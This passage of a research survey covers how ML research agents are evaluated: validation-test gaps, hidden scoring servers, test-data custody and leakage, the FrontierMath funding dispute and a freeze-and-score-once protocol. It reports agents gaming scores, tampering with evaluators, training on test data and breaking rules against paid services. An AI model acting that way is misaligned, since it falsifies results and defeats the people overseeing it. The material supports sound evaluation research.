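The same problem affects the remedy that Toledo and colleagues examined, which was to submit the three candidates with the best validation scores and count the one that did best on the test. This raised the medal rate by about 10 points, but some of that gain comes from having three tries.

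In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often validation scores identify the better of two programs that agents had written for the same MLE-bench competition. They discarded pairs without a clear winner. The program with the better validation score also did better on the test 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A language model that read the code and a description of the data, without running anything, chose correctly 61.5% of the time. Zheng and colleagues attribute the mismatches between validation and test results to overfitting and to differences between the two datasets, but they do not separate these causes.

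### Noise or overfitting

If agents overfit to their validation items, longer searches should make the problem worse, and fresh data would fix it. The scores might also be unreliable. When each program chooses its own validation split and calculates its own score, one can beat another because its split is easier or its code has a bug.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, designed a research agent to distinguish these explanations. Before the search, they split the labelled data at random, once, and used the same split for every run:

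- 80% for training, which the agents can see in full.
- 10% for search. A separate container scores each candidate on these items and returns only the score.
- 10% for the final choice. Neither the agents nor the search program uses these scores until the search is over.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the system on 30 MLE-bench competitions for 72 hours each, with eight agents working in parallel. The main measure was percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entrants a submission would have beaten. With hidden scoring, the average rank was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. When the agents scored themselves on splits they chose, it was 56.8 and 56.3. The researchers report a benefit of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, slightly less than the differences between these averages, which are 15.0 and 19.7. The benefit is large either way, especially since the hidden-scoring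 version had a fifth less training data.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then compared choosing the final submission by the scores that had guided the search with choosing it, from the same search, by scores on the untouched 10%. If the agents had overfitted to the search items, the first method should have done clearly worse, and its results should have declined over time. The two methods performed almost equally, and both kept improving. The chosen submission was still about 4 percentile points below the one with the best test score. They conclude that evaluation noise, not memorisation of the data, caused the decline in earlier systems.

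This is good evidence that three days of search against a fixed, hidden sample caused little overfitting in these agents. It is weaker evidence about why the earlier systems declined, because the new procedure simultaneously gave every candidate the same split, hid the labels, and stopped the agent from calculating its own score. Running the agents on a fixed split with visible labels would show how much of the benefit came from the fixed split alone. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list agents gaming their self-reported scores as one source of the gap, and they describe a bug that produced perfect validation scores on any split. They also expect that true overfitting could become a problem as agents receive more computing power.

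A later trial found much less benefit from hidden validation. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on 29 MLE-bench competitions. In the baseline, the model worked in independent sessions of up to six hours, each producing one submission and its own validation score. The harness, which is the program surrounding the model, then chose the submission with the best validation score from twelve hours of work. The researchers compared this baseline with three changes: strict instructions on how to validate, a hidden validation split, and a shared starting solution with a common validation procedure.

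| Condition | Percentile when chosen by validation score | Percentile when chosen by test score | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sessions | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 (3.7 to 7.4) |
| Strict instructions | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 (0.9 to 7.3) |
| Hidden validation split | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 (2.4 to 5.9) |
| Shared starting solution | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 (1.1 to 2.9) |

The hidden split reduced the gap by only about one point, with widely overlapping intervals, and the final submissions were no better than the baseline's. Brilliantov and colleagues warn that they had too little statistical power for strong conclusions. They treat the hidden split as a best case for research rather than a practical tool, because a person would have to write the splitting procedure for each task.

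They suggest that the gap arises because scores from different validation splits aren't comparable. In longer, 24-hour runs, the gap was 6.8 points for independent sessions but only 1.9 for a single continuous session, which can reuse one validation procedure throughout. If they are right, the gap should grow with the number of different validation procedures, not the number of submissions, but they did not test this.

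This explanation doesn't fit the hidden-split result well. If the harness ranked candidates by their hidden scores, as the design implies, every candidate was on the same scale, yet most of the gap remained. Similarity between candidates could explain more of the pattern. Programs from one session, or from one shared starting solution, resemble each other more than programs from independent sessions do, so choosing among them by test score gains less, and the best-of-many bias is smaller. That would also explain why the shared starting solution lowered the best available result by almost five points.

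The results from *AIRA2* and the harness trial can both be right. In a long search, agents use each score to choose which program to improve next, so a misleading score can misdirect many later steps. Independent sessions use validation scores only once, for the final choice. Hidden scoring could therefore help a long search considerably but do little for a single final choice.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured a related gap outside Kaggle. It gave six agents 18 research tasks in areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning. Each agent could test 100 changes to an existing codebase and saw only validation scores. The benchmark then ran the version with the best validation score on the test set once. It scaled improvements so that 1 equals the full range from the worst possible score to the best.

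Depending on the agent, test improvement averaged 0.13 to 0.19, and the difference between validation and test improvement averaged 0.025 to 0.045. For the most accurate agent, The AI Scientist v2, the difference was about an eighth of its test improvement, while for AIRA, the tree-search agent from Toledo and colleagues' study, it was almost a third. Most of the improvement therefore remained on data that had given the agents no feedback. But Zou and colleagues report the difference without its sign, so some of it may come from methods that did better on the test than in validation. Improvements also varied widely by task, from about 0.8 or more on machine unlearning (making a model forget part of its training data) to below 0.05 on many other tasks, where a gap of 0.03 could account for most of the claimed gain.

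### Nine agents with unlimited submissions

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues in an Anthropic fellowship programme reported an experiment (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*) in which a server gave agents exact scores as often as they requested them. The agents worked on an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The problem is how to train a strong model when its only teacher is weaker than it is. People supervising very capable AI could one day be in the teacher's position.

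The teacher was a small language model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was a larger one, Qwen3-4B-Base. For each item, a model had to choose between two answers, for example by judging which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The agents looked for a training method that would bring the student as close as possible to the performance it would reach with correct labels. The measure was performance gap recovered (PGR):

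PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score of the same student after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached the ceiling. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean a student score of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

To set a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same data for five days, each in its own sandbox and with a different, loosely worded starting direction. They shared findings on a forum and exchanged code, but had no fixed procedure. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, the best PGR was 0.97. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports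 that when the agents all started without separate directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human baseline.

Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels for both training and test data from the sandboxes. Agents submitted predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. Submissions were unlimited and no test data was held back for a final score, so the published PGR came from the same data that had supplied the feedback. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set essentially a validation set. The 0.97 therefore doesn't show, on its own, how well the method would do on fresh items.

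### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem, and the researchers had predicted none of them. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found others. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used these methods.

Some of the gaming relied on the scores the server returned. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a training run, and kept the one with the best score. It then used that model to train the next generation and repeated the process. Agents also used the scores to work out the correct labels of some test items they were unsure about.

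Picking seeds this way is a problem even if the chosen model is better on new data. The experiment imitates a situation in which nobody has correct labels for the strong model's work, so a method that needs a server with correct labels to identify its best models relies on supervision that would be missing in practice.

Other gaming relied on patterns in the data. On a set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On a set of programming problems with proposed solutions written by several language models, an agent learned to group the solutions by the model that had probably written them and judge them by which groups were more often right. Agents also bypassed both teacher and student by running tests on the programs to see which ones worked.

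Limiting the number of submissions did little to stop agents from gaming the score. It helped only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research, which would also leave an honest agent with almost no feedback. Under any limit that Wen and colleagues considered practical, the agents used their submissions more carefully but gamed the score in the same ways. This is partly because much of the gaming doesn't involve the server. An agent can look for patterns in unlabelled data or run programs in its own workspace, and then needs only a few scores to find out whether the trick works.

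### Retests on maths, code and a larger model

Wen and colleagues chose the chat data for the search because it was the hardest to game, and they kept the maths and programming data for retests. They applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to both, allowing themselves to adjust numerical settings but not to add or remove parts of a method.

The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues say it failed on code because it relies heavily on the strong model's judgements before training, which are much less accurate for code than for maths.

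These results are better evidence for the best method than the original score of 0.97, because neither lucky seeds on the chat items nor labels recovered from them could have raised the PGR on maths problems. The results also show that a high score can be an unreliable guide to transfer, since the second method had looked successful on chat and on maths. Two methods and two new datasets are too few to estimate how often such failures happen. Adjusting the settings on the new data also makes the retest somewhat less strict than running the finished method unchanged.

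The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system and different data on helpful chat replies. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was a different one, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. The method has the untrained strong model compare each pair of answers under several wordings. It uses these comparisons to estimate where the weak teacher is likely to be wrong, then trains the student on corrected labels.

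The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues explain that the preferences of Sonnet's base model between the answers were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, since they only asked for a one-token choice between A and B, without letting it reason first. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The trial also changed the model, the data and the training system together, so it can't show which change mattered. It used the method that had scored 0.78, so it doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done.

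Wen and colleagues included an out-of-distribution test for each task, using data that deliberately differed from the training data, but these tests did not detect the gaming either. The maths test added problems from a well-known competition, and the programming test added harder problems from the same collection. They report that methods based on patterns in the maths and programming data also did well on these new problems.

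The likely reason is that the new items differed in difficulty or origin but kept the same pattern. If the same language models wrote the solutions to the easy and the hard programming problems, recognising a solution's author would help equally on both. The server's score also included the out-of-distribution items, so the agents had been optimising for them too. Wen and colleagues recommend giving agents several datasets during the search and testing the results on new ones.

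### What the server establishes and which settings matter

When a server calculates the score, the agent can't misreport it, replace the test set with an easier one or inflate it through a bug in its own evaluation code. These protections are substantial, given how often The AI Scientist v2 altered its dataset and how much Hambardzumyan and colleagues gained by no longer letting agents calculate their own scores. A server's record can show that a submission reached a certain score on certain data. If the agent received no feedback from those data and hadn't obtained them elsewhere, the score is also a fair estimate of performance on new items from the same source.

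Holding back a private part of the test data would have improved the weak-to-strong experiment most. A score on items on which the agents had received no feedback would have exposed any gain from lucky seeds or recovered labels. Brilliantov and colleagues also used NatureBench, a benchmark without this protection, in which agents try to beat results from published scientific papers. The agents can query the scoring service without limit, and the reported result is their best score from the whole run. NatureBench requires an improvement above a fixed margin, which filters out small lucky gains but does not protect against an agent that learns from hundreds of scores.

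For the part that does give feedback, making the replies less precise is a better first step than limiting their number. One-bit replies reveal far less and did not reduce the final performance of Bertran and colleagues' agents, whereas a limit of ten submissions would end most searches very early. The server can then set a higher limit based on the size of the test set and the smallest gain it needs to detect.

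The type of submission matters most when the agent could answer test items without the method it claims to have developed. Running submitted code on unseen inputs would have stopped the agents from preparing answers to the programming items in their own workspaces, though the server would also have to prevent that code from running the candidate programs. Retraining from new random seeds would have removed the advantage of a lucky seed.

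None of these settings would have caught the agent that chose the most common answer to each maths problem. Its rule fits in one line of code, doesn't depend on a lucky seed and could have earned a high score on the first submission. The rule would have scored just as well on a private part drawn from the same problems.

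## Who holds the data and how it is kept apart

A scoring server keeps test data secret only if the agent has no other way to get it. Evaluators' methods for keeping data from agents range from a sentence in the prompt to a contract with an outside organisation. The table orders five arrangements by strength, assuming no other copy of the data exists.

| Arrangement | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
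|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to look | Use of the data by an agent that understands the rule and follows it | The agent forgets, misreads or ignores the rule |
| File permissions | Ordinary reads of files in the workspace | The permissions contain a mistake or don't cover every route |
| A separate machine | All direct reading by the agent | The replies reveal information, and the agent's developers can still look |
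| A separate organisation | Access by the developers as well as the agent | The custodian makes errors or has interests of its own |
| Data created after the search | All copying before the search ends, including during the model's training | Conditions change between the search and the test |

### Telling the agent not to look

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on instructions to keep test data out of training. Agents had ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small language model for one of seven public benchmarks. They had internet access and, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out, a file that scored the model on the benchmark's test set. The rules forbade them to train on test data, alter the scoring code or substitute another model. A language model then checked each run's code and data, and a run that broke the rules received the untrained model's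 score.

The agents often restated the rules as they worked. But when Rank and colleagues extended the test to more agents, the checks raised 23 contamination flags against five of them. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and trained on ten copies of them. Other agents put test questions into training data that they described as synthetic. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up which test items its model had failed and generated training examples to fix those failures. An agent can do this without copying any questions, as long as it has a scoring file that shows the result for each item.

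Some of the leakage may have been accidental. The public copy of BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions, has a "train" portion that contains the test data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used it to train three of its four models, apparently without recognising it as test data. An instruction not to train on test data can't prevent this, because the agent doesn't know that the rule applies.

Agents can also stop following an instruction during a long run. After two and a half hours, the same agent noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with a paid service. Around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the instruction was no longer in the text the model could see.

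They also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways around the rules, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, so the pattern depends heavily on one model. The language model that did the checking may also have missed violations by other agents.

### Locking the scorer and locking the data

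In an early trial of PostTrainBench, an agent raised its score by changing the scoring code. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) calls this evaluator tampering, distinguishes it from the leakage of test data into training, and measures defences against each.

In every episode, an agent received a fresh workspace with a training script, a scoring script and the data for one of three tasks: judging credit risk, classifying CIFAR-10 images or judging the sentiment of film reviews. It could edit any of the files before the system ran the scripts. The system logged each file read or write, which script made it, and whether the file held training, validation or test data. One defence blocked scripts from reading test files during training. The other calculated the score with a clean copy of the scoring code from outside the workspace.

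A scripted attacker tried both routes in every episode, with 120 episodes per defence for each of two small language models. The results were the same for both models:

| Defence | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Clean scoring code | 0% | 100% |
| Test files blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

If a model has trained on the test answers, clean scoring code will still count its correct answers accurately, but the score won't show how well the model performs on new data. Comparing the agent's reported score with a trusted score exposes tampering but not this leakage, because after leakage the two scores agree. Blocking access to the test files keeps the model from seeing the answers, but the agent can still edit the scoring script to print any number.

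Atinafu and Cohen also simply asked agents to improve the metric. These agents edited the scoring process in half of the episodes, and the logs contained no attempts to read test data. Clean scoring code eliminated the successful tampering. The editing rate was exactly one half for both language models, and two agent designs each supplied half of the episodes, so one design may always have tampered and the other never.

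The absence of leakage attempts is weak evidence about stronger agents, given what happened in PostTrainBench. The logging also ran inside the monitored program, so it could miss reads made through other programs. The two defences together added about 2% to the median running time when the agent changed nothing. With ordinary agents, clean scoring added 25% to 31%, which Atinafu and Cohen attribute to extra checks and repeated evaluations.

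A barrier is more reliable when the operating system or another computer enforces it. In an August 2026 study, Anthropic used a separate user account, while Wen and colleagues kept the correct labels on a remote server. These arrangements stop the agent from reading the files, but its developers can still see the test results and revise the agent in response. Over many revisions, they can overfit to the test data even if the agent never reads the files. Giving the data to another organisation addresses this, provided that organisation also limits how often the developers receive scores.

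### Sending the code to the data

Hospitals often can't release patient records, so the DREAM challenges, a series of public contests in biomedical prediction, have used an approach called "model to data". In the Digital Mammography challenge, which began in 2016, entrants packaged their programs and sent them to the organisers, who trained and tested them on mammograms that the entrants could not download. This protects patients' privacy and stops entrants from preparing answers to particular test cases. The organisers have to restrict the output they return to entrants, because a program could write patient data into its error messages. An entrant whose program fails may therefore have little information to help fix it.

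The US Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center puts about 80% of the images that hospitals contribute into a public collection and sequesters the other 20% for testing algorithms. It balances the two parts on patient characteristics so that they represent similar populations. A developer can therefore train on public images and get a fair test on unseen ones from the same source. But if an algorithm relies on a peculiarity of the contributing hospitals, that peculiarity will probably help it on the sequestered images too.

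ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles whose rules they have to infer, holds its test tasks in two ways. The ARC-AGI-2 version has 120 private and 120 semi-private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The private tasks decide the final scores in a competition on Kaggle, where submitted code runs without internet access. Under the 2026 rules, ARC Prize gives entrants their official private scores only after they publish their code.

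AI companies won't hand over their commercial models, so ARC Prize tests these by sending its semi-private tasks to the companies' servers, under agreements that the companies will not retain the tasks. Unlike the private tasks, which are protected by a technical barrier, the semi-private ones depend largely on the companies keeping their promises. ARC Prize does not give the models web search, because a search query could carry a task onto the internet. It concedes that some tasks may leak over time and publishes a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

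ARC Prize also checks for overfitting. It accepts a new score from an open-source submission only if the public and semi-private scores agree to within 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. This can catch a system tuned to the public tasks, but not one tuned to both sets. The 3-point limit is strict for a test of 120 tasks, on which a system with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the tasks behave like random draws, chance alone would put that system outside the limit about half the time, even if its public score were exact.

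Over longer periods, ARC Prize tracks the difference between public and semi-private scores. Models have had more chance to learn the public tasks, so a shrinking difference may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked too. But the difference also shrinks when models approach 100% on both sets, even without leakage.

### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems, which the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI presented its model o3 with a score of just over 25%, while other leading models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Until then, the public had not known that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and neither had many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems.

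According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to their statements and solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it received shortly before the o3 announcement.

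The dispute began with a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In a reply there, Epoch described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. The agreement as Epoch described it would not have ruled out using the problems as validation data, by comparing several versions of a model on them and releasing the best. Epoch's account gives no sign that OpenAI did this.

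The holdout was also less complete than it first appeared. The reply called it "unseen" by OpenAI, but Epoch AI then explained that it was still finalising a set of 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions prevents anyone from copying them, but a company could still work out the answers itself or train a model on similar problems.

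Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI itself ran the test that produced the 25% score, possibly on a different subset of the problems and with more computing power. An independent custodian can't vouch for a score when the company reporting it also holds the problems and runs the test.

Epoch withheld more in Tier 4, a later set of research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch withheld both the statements and the solutions of the other 20. In two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five of the withheld problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI could see (11%). If access had produced the score, the model should have solved a larger share of the problems OpenAI could see. This comparison is much better evidence than a promise, but with only eight solved problems,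 it can't rule out a small advantage from access.

### Copies outside the lock

Securing one copy of the test data does little good if the answers are available elsewhere. In 2019 Kaggle ran a contest for PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, in which entrants predicted how quickly animals would be adopted. Kaggle ran the entrants' code on its own machines against hidden test data, but the animals in that data had been listed on a public website. In January 2020 Kaggle disqualified the winning team for obtaining answers from the site and concealing them in its entry. The cheating had not been clear from the leaderboard, and another entrant found it by examining the code.

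An agent with web search can find published answers during its ordinary work. Pang, Su and colleagues (*Glasseek*, 2026) checked for this in five openly available search agents that do well on benchmarks such as BrowseComp, a set of questions that take extensive searching to answer. They counted a run as leaked if the agent had targeted benchmark-related pages and a language model judged that the returned text closely matched the question. They then blocked such pages and answer files on the local computer, and compared the results.

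| Agent | Runs with leakage | Accuracy on those runs, unblocked | Accuracy on those runs, blocked | Loss in overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 |

The effect on the overall score is roughly the share of leaked runs multiplied by the fall in accuracy on them. For Agents-A1, 11.2% of runs leaked and accuracy on them fell by 45.1 points, which lowers the overall score by about 5.1 points. Leakage affected a minority of runs, and the agents could answer many of the same questions without it, but a five-point loss is enough to change the order of the agents in the table. The blocking rules are broad enough to remove some legitimate pages too, so part of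 the loss may not be due to leakage.

Blocking the web doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Pang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 without access to the web or files, and it still answered up to 28% of the BrowseComp questions. Open models based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. They attribute GPT-5.5's result to broad knowledge, but their test can't show how much came from that rather than from copies of the benchmark in its training data, because either would produce correct answers without a search.

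Test answers can also remain in material that an agent has good reason to use. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes agents that were supposed to fix software bugs and found information about later versions of the code in the project's history. In machine-learning contests, a winner's explanation of how they solved the task can give away answers in the same way. Some research agents search the web for these explanations or draw on a library of past solutions, which may include solutions to the contest the evaluator is using as a test.

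Excluding that contest by name isn't enough. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why with two contests on olympiad mathematics. The second contest built on the first, and one of its gold-medal programs reused code from the first contest's winner. An agent that takes advice from the second is therefore learning from solutions to the first. Concerns about such practices are one reason the MLE-bench leaderboard has paused new submissions.

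Jin and colleagues grouped 160 Kaggle contests into 12 fields and reserved one contest from each as a test. They allowed advice only from the other 148, after making sure that no test contest could have influenced them. With this advice, an agent's average normalised score rose by 123.9%. Knowledge from related tasks can help a great deal without this kind of leakage, so a large gain from a solution library does not by itself indicate cheating. But the split controls only the advice, so the language model may still have learned about the test contests during training.

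Agents that collect their own training data need a further safeguard. In *DataMaster*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) blocked known benchmark pages, removed training examples that exactly matched test items, and recorded the address, time and a digital fingerprint of each external item. The molecular-property study's filter for near-duplicates has a similar purpose. Du and colleagues compared 7,479 training examples that their agent had found with the GPQA test and detected no exact or close matches. This comparison covered one of the seven PostTrainBench benchmarks they used. Text matching also can't detect examples that an agent wrote in response to its failures on particular test items, as Opus 4.6 did.

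### Data that do not exist yet

Test answers cannot leak to an agent if they do not exist until it has finished its work. In Kaggle's yearly March Mania contest, entrants predict the results of college basketball games before the teams have played them, so no search engine, training set or careless custodian can reveal the results. Evaluators can get similar protection by collecting new measurements or writing new questions after the search has ended. DiscoGen, a system that generates machine-learning research tasks, does this with whole tasks, creating the test tasks late.

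This protection ends when the answers become public. One of Jin and colleagues' test tasks is the 2025 March Mania contest, whose results have been public since the tournament, so a model trained later could know them. New items can also share a pattern with the old ones, as Wen and colleagues' harder programming problems probably did.

Data collected later can also make a sound method look bad. A model that predicts hospital admissions may do worse next winter because a new virus has appeared, even if the agent never overfitted. The evaluator can run older methods on the same new data, as Recht and colleagues did with image classifiers, and see whether their performance drops as much. If the agent's method drops more, overfitting becomes more likely, though the method may instead be more sensitive to the change.

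### What custody costs

Sequestered tests are often small, because new items are expensive and each use exposes them a little more. On the 20 withheld problems of FrontierMath's Tier 4, one more correct answer adds five percentage points. A test that small can reveal a dramatic failure but not the one- or two-point gains that research agents often report. Scores on ARC Prize's semi-private tests are also affected by chance variation between runs, because ARC Prize reports one run of each system instead of an average over several.

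Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June the share had risen to 42%, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. This was more than a year and a half after the benchmark was announced. Only twelve of the current 338 problems are public, so few outsiders could have checked the rest. If the questions and answers had been public, users would probably have noticed some of the errors sooner, since they tend to examine the items their models get wrong.

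A faulty answer key lowers the scores of good models, but it can also help to detect leakage. A model that repeatedly matches the key's wrong answers has probably been exposed to the key, because solving a problem properly will rarely lead to the same wrong answer unless the mistake is an easy one to make. Evaluators could plant a few errors for this purpose, much as Luo and colleagues flipped labels to create a ceiling, and leave those items out of the published score.

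When another organisation holds the data, people must also trust that organisation. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies whose models it tests. Under its rules, it must disclose donors, deny sponsors access to the hidden tasks and exclude staff from decisions about companies in which they have an interest. Three outside academics review the policy but not each result. These rules address several of the problems in the FrontierMath case, but an outsider still can't verify that nobody has shared a task. A custodian could at least publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test file in advance, so that others can later check that the items haven't changed.

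Getting access to the custodian is usually the slowest part. ARC Prize, for example, chooses which systems to test, limits each run to $10,000 and tells companies not to treat its evaluations as a development tool. ARC Prize may also take up to 30 days to publish a result. A research agent can produce hundreds of candidate methods in that time, so it has to choose among them with its own validation data and send the custodian only the one or two its final claim depends on.

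## Freezing a method and scoring it once

An agent can try hundreds of methods and still end up with one fair test score, as long as nobody uses the test data until the search is over. The protocol for this has six steps:

1. End the search.
2. Select one method by its validation score.
3. Freeze the method's code, settings and training data, along with the metric and the rule for passing.
4. Retrain the method from scratch.
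5. Score it once on the sequestered data, and score the baseline on the same items.
6. Report both the validation gain and the test gain, whatever they are.

Freezing a method lets outsiders check that nobody adjusted it after seeing its test score. In *Auto Research for Materials*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded a SHA-256 hash (a cryptographic fingerprint) of the selected code.

The rule for passing must also be frozen before scoring, because anyone who picks the metric or the version after seeing the results gets several chances to succeed. In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched for ways to make coding agents use fewer tokens. They froze the code, metrics and acceptance rule before scoring anything on the EdgeBench benchmark, and they rejected failed candidates rather than revising them. But they also published a "Performance" version, for which they tested four single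 changes on EdgeBench and picked the one that scored highest. The winning change was different for each of the two language models they tested. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this version scored 47.2 against the baseline's 44.8, but part of that lead may be luck from picking the best of four scores. Their fixed combination of all four changes, which cut costs by a third and scored 42.0, doesn't have this problem, although 11 of the 51 tasks had already been used to decide which changes to keep.

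Retraining removes the advantage of a lucky starting point, but a single retraining run can also be lucky. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) had an agent develop control programs for spacecraft, then reran its best configurations from several new random seeds and reported the average. They credited a gain only if it exceeded twice the baseline's standard deviation across seeds. On one of their two problems, steering one spacecraft to meet another, the gain was about 15 standard deviations.

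The baseline has to be scored on the same new items, since they may be harder or easier than the validation items. Reporting failures matters because successes alone exaggerate the gains. Suppose many methods each have a true gain of 2 points, the standard error is 1 point, and a method passes if its measured gain is at least 1.96 points. About half pass, and the measured gains of those that pass average about 2.8 points.

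### Thirty-six molecular properties

*Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* illustrates the whole protocol. The agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried to predict 36 properties, called endpoints, such as how long a drug stays in the body or whether it damages the liver. The endpoints came from three public suites: 22 from TDC ADMET, ten from MoleculeNet and four from Polaris. The baseline was already strong, describing each molecule with 2,563 numbers and making its predictions with CatBoost, a standard program that combines many decision trees.

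Each search could change only one thing: the description of the molecules (features), the model, or the training data. Before every trial, the system restored all the other files from a clean copy, so an agent looking for better features couldn't also change the model. Each search had about 100 trials on TDC and a target of 30 on the other suites. The agents saw only validation scores, which came from molecules set aside from the training data.

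The researchers measured each gain relative to the baseline. If the baseline scores b and the new method scores s, the gain is

(s − b) / |b|

with the sign reversed for measures where lower is better. On one Polaris endpoint, the correlation between predicted and measured values rose from 0.682 to 0.737, a gain of about 0.08, or 8%. The researchers averaged the gains over each suite and selected the version with the best average on validation data. They then froze it, retrained it and scored it on the test. They also tried "routing", which means choosing the type of change separately for each endpoint, again by validation score.

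| What the search could change | TDC ADMET: validation → test | MoleculeNet: validation → test | Polaris: validation → test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.020 → 0.010 | 0.028 → −0.014 |
| Model | 0.041 → 0.003 | 0.018 → 0.023 | 0.066 → 0.042 |
| Data | 0.032 → 0.013 | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.022 → −0.019 |
| Routed (best type for each endpoint) | 0.054 → 0.013 | 0.027 → 0.011 | 0.066 → 0.042 |

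In seven of the nine searches, the test gain was smaller than the validation gain, and in two of those seven the test gain was negative. An evaluator who saw only validation scores would have expected the model search to help most on TDC, but the data search produced the largest test gain there.

Routing adds another round of selection, and it brought little benefit on the test data. On TDC, it raised the validation gain to 0.054, but its test gain was no better than that of the data search alone. On MoleculeNet, its test gain was less than half that of the model search alone.

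Gains also varied widely between endpoints. The routed methods improved 21 of the 36 test scores. On TDC, more than half of the total gain came from one endpoint, whether the liver enzyme CYP2C9 breaks down a drug. The score on that endpoint rose 17%, from 0.373 to about 0.437. Without it, the average TDC gain would fall from 0.013 to about 0.006.

### Why two of the gains disappeared

The researchers attribute the drop from 0.041 to 0.003 on the TDC model search to selection variance. This is another case of best-of-many bias, because the agent kept the best of 100 trials on small validation sets.

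Their record of the search only partly fits this explanation. They later ran several saved versions on the test data. The version from trial 6 already had a validation gain of 0.021 and a test gain of −0.014, a gap of 0.035. The version from trial 44 had gains of 0.035 and 0.002, a gap of 0.033. If picking the luckiest of more and more trials had caused the gap, it should have widened, but the later trials improved both scores by about the same amount. The first changes may have happened to suit the validation molecules better than the test molecules, and every later version kept them. Scoring the saved versions on a second validation split would help show whether the original split was unusual.

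The data search on Polaris went from 0.022 to −0.019. The suggested cause is distribution shift, meaning that the training data no longer resembled the test data. The agent had added measurements from outside laboratory tests, which may have followed different procedures from the Polaris ones.

That could explain why the test score fell, but not why the validation score rose, since the validation and test molecules both came from Polaris. The feature search on Polaris also went from a gain to a loss (0.028 to −0.014), although it added no outside data. With only four endpoints, luck in selection could have contributed to both reversals. The single test score shows that the gains did not carry over, but explaining why would take further experiments.

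### The filter for outside data

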